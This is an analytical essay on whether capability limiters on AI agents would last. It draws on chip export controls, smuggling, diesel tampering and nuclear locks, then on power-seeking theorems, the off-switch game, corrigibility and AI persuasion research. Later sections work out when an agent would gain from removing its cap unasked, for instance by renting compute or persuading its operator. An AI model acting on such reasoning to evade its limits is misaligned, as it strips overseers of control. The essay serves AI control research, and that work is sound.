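The performance threshold stayed at 4,800, according to the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. Officials calculate this score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. At 16 bits, an H100 scores about 16,000, and a chip exactly at the threshold does 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is 750 times the speaking-pace cap, so the restriction never limited chips to human-level performance.

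The original measure lasted a year, and replacing it didn't recover the chips that Chinese companies had already bought. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. But the gap in the rule gave them about twice that long to buy A800s and, later, H800s. Fourteen months after the rule changed, DeepSeek published the model it had trained on H800s.

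Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload* presents it as part of a cycle of rules and workarounds. The H20 does about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a seventh of an H100's rate, which makes it poor for training. But it has fast links to other chips, and its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, slightly more than an H100's.

For running an agent, memory speed matters more. By the formula used earlier, a model with 41 billion parameters would produce about 49 tokens a second in a single conversation on an H20 and 37 on an H100. An H20 could handle about 37 such conversations at once, compared with 330 on an H100. An operator who switched from H100s to H20s could run far fewer copies per chip, but each would generate tokens about a third faster.

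The government has since loosened its own restrictions, which shows that an operator can sometimes escape a limit by waiting. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has more memory. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) calls this a reversal of years of policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing rules in January 2026.

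### The market in unrestricted chips

Chinese buyers could also avoid the limited chips by getting unrestricted ones. Tavenner estimates that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and American prosecutors have brought a series of smuggling cases.

In November 2025, federal authorities charged four people in a scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia chips to China (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, 2025). In December, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted a network smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. One man had confessed (TechRadar, *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*, 2025). On the day of the announcement, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

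The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with the server-maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. A contractor has pleaded guilty, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports, and a co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The company is not a defendant. On 1 October 2026, federal prosecutors had the owner of a Californian computer firm arrested over another $300 million of chips. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* adds that nine people were indicted in Taiwan in September.

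The last three cases come to just under $3 billion. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* mentions an order of 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million. If each server had the usual eight chips, that is about $35,000 a chip, and $3 billion would pay for roughly 84,000. The cases would then account for less than a fifth of the estimated total. (This is a rough comparison. Some of the alleged shipments date from 2023, and newer chips cost more.)

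Prison sentences for illegally exporting AI chips don't look like much of a deterrent so far. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced one man to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Running an agent doesn't take a data centre, which an Nvidia spokesman told Maruccia's outlet would be extremely difficult to build from smuggled chips. The four people charged in November had allegedly shipped at least 50 H200s, which together have enough memory for five copies of Mistral Large 3.

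Maruccia mentions reports that smuggled chips contributed to DeepSeek's models. If they did, the company's success is weaker evidence of what developers can do with limited hardware. Putting a limiter on only some chips creates demand for the others. If every new chip had one, smugglers would have to rely on old stock.

### Pickup trucks without their emission controls

The emission controls on a diesel truck limit its pollution rather than its speed. A modern diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, a fiftieth of what was normal in the 1980s. The government requires the controls to protect everyone who breathes the air. The owner gets only a tiny share of the benefit of cleaner air but has to maintain the equipment, and some owners want more power or better fuel economy than it allows.

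The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) uses companies' sales records to estimate that owners had the controls removed from 557,478 diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of those in the relevant weight classes from model year 2003 onwards. Investigators confirmed 352,109 of the removals from the records, equal to 9% of the same group of pickups, and extrapolated the rest where they had only some of the sellers' figures.

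The true number is probably higher. In The Day's article *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*, Evan Belser, an EPA enforcement official, called the estimate "the floor." The estimate includes only trucks whose owners had all the controls removed or disabled, and it leaves out 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data.

Owners who removed the controls did so before the controls wore out. About half of the removals happened by the time the truck was three years old, and more than 85% by the time it was eight. The practice was widespread, with sales in every state and about 83% of counties.

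The law allowed a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for an individual who tampered with a truck, and ten times as much for a manufacturer or dealer. The EPA concentrated on the companies that made and sold the products. In the few years before the report, it resolved more than 70 cases involving over a million products. The report doesn't measure how much this enforcement reduced demand.

Most owners seem to have left the controls in place, even though removing them would have saved trouble. Some presumably feared a fine or an inspection, some cared about the air, and many may never have thought about it. But the minority who removed the controls caused most of the pollution. In EPA tests, a truck without its controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide. The EPA calculated that the tampered trucks would add as much pollution over their lifetimes as more than nine million extra trucks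 with working controls, over two and a half times the number of trucks in the entire fleet.

This is a worrying precedent for a limiter on agents. If an unrestricted agent can do far more harm than a restricted one, a limiter may fail at its purpose even if 85% of operators keep it.

### Nuclear weapons with locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It restricts who can use the weapon but not how powerful it is, since the weapon works at full strength once the code is entered.

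Around 1960, the United States was keeping nuclear weapons in Europe for its allies to use in a war. Some were already on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes officials' fears that an ally might seize a weapon or somebody might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until there were plans for locks. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

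Kennedy wanted the locks, but many of his generals didn't. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons safe enough already. The military eventually accepted the locks because they let commanders spread weapons over many sites in a crisis, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy, without giving up control over their use.

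Even so, installation was slow. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members (probably Greece and Turkey), the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no such lock. Installing the rest took about two more years. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had older mechanical locks. The Air Force reportedly set the unlocking code for its missiles in the United States to eight zeros, although it has denied this. If the story is true, the Air Force didn't want the locks and made them useless without removing them.

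There is no public record of anyone defeating a permissive action link and setting off a weapon. The locks have been in use for more than 60 years, far longer than Nvidia's limiter lasted. Unlike most proposed AI limiters, they also have a tamper response that disables the weapon if someone tries to bypass the lock. By 1964, American laboratories had shown that this could work. A disabled weapon has to go back to the factory, which is acceptable if the alternative is a stolen bomb.

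### Does the operator's interest decide it?

These cases suggest that whether a limiter lasts depends on whether its operator gains or loses from it. Limiters halved miners' income from a card, but the miners had recovered nearly all of it within a year. Truck owners paid for cleaner air that mostly benefited other people, and at least one in seven of the relevant trucks lost its emissions controls. Locks gave the American government control over its weapons, and the government has kept the locks.

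Comparisons within a single case are better evidence, because the device stays the same. Gamers and miners bought the same graphics cards, but gamers had no reason to remove a limit they never noticed. The American military resisted the nuclear locks while it saw them only as an obstacle, and accepted them when they gave it something it wanted. This suggests that a regulator can sometimes give operators a reason to accept limiters, for instance by allowing those who have them to do things that others may not.

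But self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Most truck owners kept controls that cost them money, and Nvidia undid a limiter it wanted to keep. DeepSeek left the H800's links as they were and found a way to do good work with them.

A limiter's survival also depends on whether one person who defeats it can help others do the same. Once NiceHash had released its software, miners needed no special skill to use it. Similarly, 28 companies supplied the products in the EPA's estimate for more than half a million trucks. Nobody can openly sell a kit for unlocking nuclear weapons. An AI limiter that a downloadable program can remove therefore probably won't survive, but one that has to be defeated one chip at a time with expensive equipment might, even if most operators hate it.

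Four chosen cases can't show how much each of these factors matters. The nuclear locks differ from the graphics cards in who benefits, but also in their tamper response, armed guards, secrecy and much smaller number of devices. Any of these might explain why the locks lasted. The selection is also biased towards limiters that people have written about. Broken limiters usually get more coverage than ones that work for 20 years, but a government that discovered a flaw in its nuclear locks would have every reason to keep it secret.

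Speed governors on heavy trucks would be a better test. A haulage company may want them because they save fuel, while a driver who owns the truck and earns by the mile may not. If owner-drivers removed the same governor much more often than haulage companies did, that would be good evidence that the operator's interest determines whether a limiter gets removed.

Whether an operator would keep a limiter on its AI depends on what it fears. A company that thinks its own agent might turn on it has a reason to keep the agent limited, much as Kennedy had reason to lock weapons his own side controlled. A company that trusts its agent and worries mainly about competitors is closer to the truck owner, because it bears the full burden of the limit but shares the benefit with everyone else.

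## Would a limited agent have a reason to remove its limiter?

An agent, like its operator, might want its limiter removed. If greater abilities would help the agent reach its goals, removing the limiter would be a useful step, whatever the operator prefers. The agent could have this reason without resenting the limit or wanting freedom for its own sake, though it might not have the means to act on it.

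### Why more ability helps with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, even those with harmless goals, will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

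Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps the agent get something else it wants. Bostrom thought an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi, but that a few instrumental goals would serve nearly all of them. He listed five: survival, keeping its present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

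A limiter gets in the way of at least two of these, better thinking and more resources, since computing power is a resource. A faster chip lets an agent calculate more digits of pi, and it probably brings an agent looking for a malaria cure closer to finding one.

But an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, yet he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failing. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve itself first, the milk would arrive later.

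A limited agent faces the same trade-off between the time it would spend removing its limiter and the time it would save afterwards. Suppose that removal would take nine hours and make the agent ten times as fast. A job that takes ten hours with the limiter would take just as long if the agent removed it first, with nine hours for the removal and one for the work, so removal saves time only on longer jobs. The agent also risks being discovered. If it has a 60% chance of succeeding with the limiter and a 90% chance without it, and its operator would switch it off on discovering the attempt, removal improves its chances only if the probability of discovery is below a third. Operators could therefore weaken the incentive by giving limited agents short jobs that they can already do well, though people most want agents for long, difficult jobs.

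### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to formalize the argument. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts.

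They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay for good or move for good to one other state, the power is 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers.

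The main theorem applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run and chooses between two branches. The branches lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. For any reward function, across all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states, the branch leading to the larger set is the better choice at least as often as the other branch.

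Shutdown usually appears in such models as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most shuffles of the rewards favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player who runs into a ghost ends up at one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most don't resemble the game's own scoring.

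A made-up example shows how the theorem might apply to limiters, which their paper doesn't discuss. Suppose an agent can end up in either of two permanent situations if it keeps its limiter, and in any of five others if it removes it. Each situation has a different reward. There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven rewards to the situations, and in 3,600 of them, or five in seven, the agent can get the highest reward only by removing the limiter.

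The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can observe its current state and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely meet these conditions but expect the main conclusions to carry over. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, partly supports this expectation by extending the result to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

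The weaker point is the word "most", because it gives every shuffle equal weight and developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

### Does counting outcomes tell us anything?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues against counting states with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep forever but which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps agents would go, in which case there is an easy way to make them harmless. Or perhaps a sensible agent would notice that one sheep-counting state is much like another, in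 which case the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would do about shutdown either.

The limiter example has the same problem. Without changing the agent or the chip, we can describe the two capped situations in finer detail and count them as ten. There are then ten capped situations against five uncapped ones, and two-thirds of the shuffles favour keeping the cap.

One reply to this is stronger for limiters than for shutdown. An agent that removes its limiter can usually still do everything it could do before, by working more slowly, whereas an agent that has been shut down can do nothing. Removal then adds options without taking any away, however finely we describe them, so apart from the effort and risk involved, it can't leave the agent worse off. The exceptions are options that depend on having the limiter, such as continuing to work for an operator who switches off any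 agent found without one. An operator who wants agents to keep their limiters should probably create more such options.

Thorstad also distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would help many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading informal arguments don't establish it either.

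This matters less for a limiter than for human extinction. An agent doesn't have to want to rule the world to remove its limiter. It only has to prefer working faster and not mind breaking a rule, like a driver who speeds. Thorstad's point about morality still fully applies. Most ways of shuffling moral values would favour mugging, insulting or murdering an old lady over helping her, but that doesn't make a reasonably decent person likely to mug her. Similarly, an agent that cares about its operator's wishes could recognise all the advantages of a faster chip and still leave the limiter in place.

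Gallow addresses the question of removing a limiter more directly because he asks about self-improvement. He supposes that we know nothing about an agent's desires and treat them as a random draw from all possible ones. In any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of decisions, he finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards self-improvement. If anything, he thinks self-improvement leaves more to chance, since the agent can't predict what it will do once it is cleverer.

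A simple game illustrates the bias towards further choices. Each day, the agent can take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and the agent's desires are random, the first prize is its favourite one time in five, so it waits the other four. Removing a limiter may resemble waiting, because it lets the agent do things it couldn't do before. But it may also leave more to chance, and Gallow's results don't settle which bias would be stronger.

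He also warns that a bias towards more choices isn't the same as caution. An agent that gets another choice each time it survives a round of Russian roulette would be biased towards playing.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the second bias, towards keeping one's desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow also grants, for the sake of argument, that the agent's desires are random, but in practice nobody will build such an agent. Developers train agents to finish demanding jobs, and more ability usually helps with those, so a real agent may have more reason to remove a cap than one with random desires.

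Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power helps with most goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, because we can't always say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A limiter should keep an agent well short of that, which is mildly reassuring, but removing the limiter could be how the agent gains such power.

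Gallow wants less speculation and more experiments. Some results already exist, although they concern shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, whose title reports that incomplete tasks induce "shutdown resistance" in some leading language models.

### Would it ask first?

An agent that would benefit from removing its limiter might still ask permission. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a similar kind of deference is rational. In the game, a robot wants whatever a particular human wants, but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, and only she knows whether U is positive or negative. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait, so that she can switch it off if she objects.

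If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore gets the robot all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0)

E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

The first is the benefit that the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm that it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. It then has a reason to keep its off-switch working, because it can learn about the action from the human's decision. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her decision, and waiting would be no better than the better of the other two options.

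The following version for a limiter is an adaptation and doesn't appear in their paper. The agent shares its operator's interests but is unsure whether removing the cap would serve them. It can remove the cap, stay capped or ask. Suppose it thinks that removal is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that staying capped is worth 0. If the operator always judges correctly:

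Removing: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Staying capped: 0

Asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the operator errs with probability e, by refusing a good removal or approving a bad one. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

which is better than staying capped until e reaches 0.43. An operator only slightly better than a coin toss would therefore be worth asking.

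If the agent is instead 90% sure that removal is good, removing is worth 7 and asking is worth 9 − 11e, so removing is better once e exceeds about 0.18.

| Agent's confidence that removal is good | Removing | Asking | Error rate at which it stops asking | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% | Stays capped |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% | Removes the cap |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% | Removes the cap |
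| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Any error at all | Removes the cap |

The agent defers because it is uncertain and trusts the operator's judgement. If it loses that trust, it still leaves the cap alone while it is uncertain, but a well-meaning agent will remove the cap once it is confident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to illustrate the problem. Only the car knows what it should do, so giving the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible. An agent much cleverer than its operators might come to think they shouldn't have one either. This is an argument for limiters, because an agent held near human level has less reason to think so poorly of human judgement.

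It also matters which mistakes people make. Suppose the operator of the 90% confident agent approves every good removal but also some bad ones. Asking is then worth 9 − 2e, which never falls below the 7 from removing the cap unasked. If the operator instead refuses every bad removal and some good ones, asking is worth 9 − 9e and loses once e passes 0.22. An overcautious operator therefore gives a well-meaning agent more reason to go behind their back than a careless one does. (The general case is also tractable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.)

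Developers can't solve this simply by making agents as uncertain as possible, because an agent that was never sure of anything would spend its time asking for guidance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an under-confident agent does less useful work, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

They also note as an important limitation that the human in their game is the only source of information about what is good. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it wants to know and only then decide. This is a particular problem for a limiter, because removing it gives the agent more ability to find things out. Suppose the 60% confident agent could remove its cap briefly, work out for certain whether removal was good, and put the cap back if it wasn't. The trial would be worth 6 minus its expected harm. Asking an operator who errs 10%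 of the time is worth 4.6, so the agent would prefer the trial if the expected harm were below 1.4.

All of this assumes that the agent wants what its operator wants. Suppose instead that removing the limiter is worth 10 to the agent, regardless of the effect on anyone else. Removing it without permission gives the agent 10, while asking first gives 10 multiplied by the probability that the operator agrees. Such an agent would ask only if it expected an unauthorised attempt to fail or to bring a penalty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this criticism of the off-switch game, noting that getting an agent to pursue a human's interests is a difficult open problem. The criticism is more damaging for limiters than for most safeguards, because a limiter is there in case alignment training has failed, and the agents that the game shows to be deferential are the ones that least need one.

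### Agents that accept correction

Another approach is to look for an agent that accepts correction whatever its other goals are. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises their requirements: the agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, and helps to repair and preserve safety measures.

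An agent's willingness to help repair and preserve its limiter matters as much as its obedience. A corrigible agent would report a limiter that had stopped working and would build one into any new agent it made. An agent that merely obeyed an off-switch might do neither.

Soares and colleagues examined ways to make an agent indifferent to shutdown. If it expects 10 units of utility from carrying on, its makers adjust its goals so that it also gets 10 if somebody presses the shutdown button. It then has no reason to prevent the press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, and a tiny advantage either way is enough to decide what it does. An agent that was similarly indifferent to its limiter wouldn't repair a broken one. None of the proposals Soares and colleagues considered met all of their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open". Eleven years later, *The Veto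 Variable* (2026) still describes building a stably indifferent agent as unsolved.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) explains why it is hard to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Roughly, a competent agent has preferences about how things turn out, and it will seldom value the future with a press exactly as much as the future without one, so it will usually have a reason to interfere.

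*The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will give up more to interfere with shutdown. Suppose an agent produces one unit of value a day and counts each day 10% less than the day before. Its whole future is worth 10 units to it, so it would give up at most 10 to avoid shutdown. If it discounts by only 1% a day, its future is worth 100. A patient agent should also give up more to remove a limiter, because it puts more value on the later benefits of extra speed. Unfortunately, patience also makes an agent useful for long projects.

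Thornley's own proposal is to give the agent incomplete preferences. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may prefer neither, even if the law career paid an extra $100 a year. If they valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra $100 would make them prefer law. Thornley's agent would lack a preference between shorter and longer runs in the same way as the person who prefers neither career, so it wouldn't give anything up to turn one into the other. It would still have ordinary preferences between runs of equal length.

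*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this method can make the agent perform worse, and that the agent would treat a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as a certainty. It offers a different method that it says works with any goal. That method needs an extension to cover new agents that the first one creates.

Even a complete solution to the shutdown problem might not cover limiters. Removing a cap needn't change how long an agent runs, only how much it gets done in that time, so an agent that doesn't care how long it runs could still want the cap gone. The equivalent for a limiter would be an agent with no preference between running with the cap and without it. But ability, unlike shutdown, comes in degrees, and removing the limiter is only one way to get more of it. The agent could also save notes, use better tools or rent a second machine. Its makers would have to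 decide which of these count as lifting the cap.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* proposes two changes to Thornley's requirements that would probably help here. The first specifies when the agent must comply, since the right response may vary. For example, an agent landing an aircraft perhaps shouldn't accept a sudden cut in its speed. The second lets the agent encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. By the same reasoning, an agent should be free to ask for a lower cap.

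Developers may not need a mathematical solution if training works well enough. *The Veto Variable* describes Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. Developers could use the same method to train agents to leave limiters alone. This method again relies on motivation selection, so it could fail in exactly the cases that a limiter is meant for. Still, accepting a cap is a much narrower goal than wanting everything people want, so developers might teach it sooner.

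## Could an agent held at human level get past its limiter?

Even if an agent had a reason to remove its limiter, Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought that one of at most human intelligence couldn't persuade someone to change its code. They wrote that this would take what Bostrom called "social manipulation superpowers", which the cap would keep the agent from having.

On this view, the cap keeps the agent too weak to remove it. But in the same passage, Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that limited hardware is "not a real restriction" if the agent can buy computing power online. People of ordinary ability rent servers every day with a payment card, in a few minutes. The limiter was supposed to reduce the reliance on software limits, but their design assumes that such limits will stop the agent from buying computing power. They also concede that preventing an agent from improving its own hardware or software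 might be very difficult.

### What ordinary ability can do

People have defeated the limiters on graphics cards and diesel pickups, which undercuts the claim's assumption that getting past a limiter takes more than human ability. They mostly used tools that someone more skilled had made. An agent with an average person's ability probably couldn't make such tools, but one with a good engineer's ability might, so it matters a lot whose ability the cap is set to match.

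The agent needn't work alone, either. A machine under the brain-sized cap could run about 330 conversations at once, and an operator may own many such machines. There are limits to what numbers can achieve, because copies of one program share the same gaps in their knowledge, and a crowd of people who know no cryptography doesn't add up to a cryptographer. But the copies can try different things, and only one has to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 works is

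1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The real figure would be lower because copies of one program would tend to make the same mistakes, and an operator who noticed the first attempt could stop the rest.

### How persuasive is a capped agent?

Persuasion is the part of the claim that researchers have come closest to testing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The preprint first appeared in June and comes mainly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

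In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

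The human persuaders included 132 random members of the public and 87 of the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had three weeks' notice, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. Most of the debaters later returned for a second attempt, after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

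| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | Unrestricted AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

(The leads in the last two rows are over the AI's result in the second experiment alone, which was slightly higher than its overall result.)

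The last row comes closest to a test of a limiter. The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, roughly the debaters' own figures, it lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. They think this happened because it could no longer supply as much information. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

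This partly supports Trazzi and Yampolskiy, since restricting a machine's output brought its persuasiveness down to human level. But that was the level of coached champions, who moved opinions about twice as far as random members of the public did. Human-level persuasion may also be enough to succeed. In *This House Debates AI*, raters judged 100 debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, and the model won 51.2% of them.

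A real limiter might not impose the same restriction. An agent capped at a speaking pace of five tokens a second could still send the long messages, since it could write 294 words (about 390 tokens) in 78 seconds. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, because typing and thinking are slower than talking. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted length and delay together, so their result doesn't show which mattered more, though the evidence about claims suggests that length did.

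### A cap on operations

A cap on operations per second does even less to restrict persuasion. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study of 19 models, with more than 76,000 participants and 707 political issues. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were modestly more persuasive. Two versions of one leading model, the same size but released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers estimated would result from a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute.

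The same study includes a model small enough for a strict limiter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that extra training for persuasiveness raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits under the ten-gigabyte ceiling of 2018. It needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. The speaking-pace cap of 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, worked out for a model with 41 billion active parameters, would let it produce

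(4 × 10¹¹) ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁰) = 25 tokens per second

or five times the pace of speech. A limiter that only counts operations would let an operator swap a large, slow model for a small, fast and persuasive one.

### Would it work on an operator?

Changing a stranger's view of a policy is very different from getting an engineer to break a safety rule. The fourth experiment came slightly closer because it measured what people did with real money, though the stake was only a £1 bonus, far less than the job an engineer could lose. People who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of the bonus to the charity Save the Children than the control group did, while those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more than the control group.

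Five to ten months after the conversation, the researchers asked people about the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring about elections but less reassuring about limiters, because an agent would only need to persuade the person in charge of the cap for long enough to get it turned off.

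Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory results haven't carried over to the outside world at all. Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, but Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them, and 10–20% of those who replied, or two or three of every thousand voters texted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Tadepalli points out that people in experiments, unlike voters, have agreed to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise expects that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than having it.

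Unfortunately, an agent's operator is much more like the participant than the voter, because reading what the agent writes is part of the job. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their persuaders were all strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. An operator who has worked with an agent for a year has such a relationship with it. The operator may also find it hard to check what the agent says about the cap. In the study, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

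### Four kinds of failure

A limiter can fail in four general ways: somebody alters the device, the work moves to other hardware, several capped units combine, or people agree to lift the cap.

The device works as designed in all but the first of these failures. Better seals and tamper responses therefore address only that one, which is probably not the one best suited to an agent of human ability, since the agent has no hands and would need a person's help to alter a chip. Moving the work elsewhere takes no unusual ability, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy's admission implies. To prevent it, an operator has to control the agent's money, accounts and network connections. Preventing combination requires someone to count the machines. The last failure has no technical remedy, though an operator can at least decide in advance who may lift the cap and on what evidence.

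### No wish to escape

A limiter can fail even if the agent never plots against it, just because the agent is looking for the best way to do its job.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the general problem. Suppose a system ranks X as the best option, and its makers add a penalty P that they think rules out X and everything like it. The system may well then choose X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that X′ may be just as dangerous, because whatever made X score highly is probably still present in similar options.

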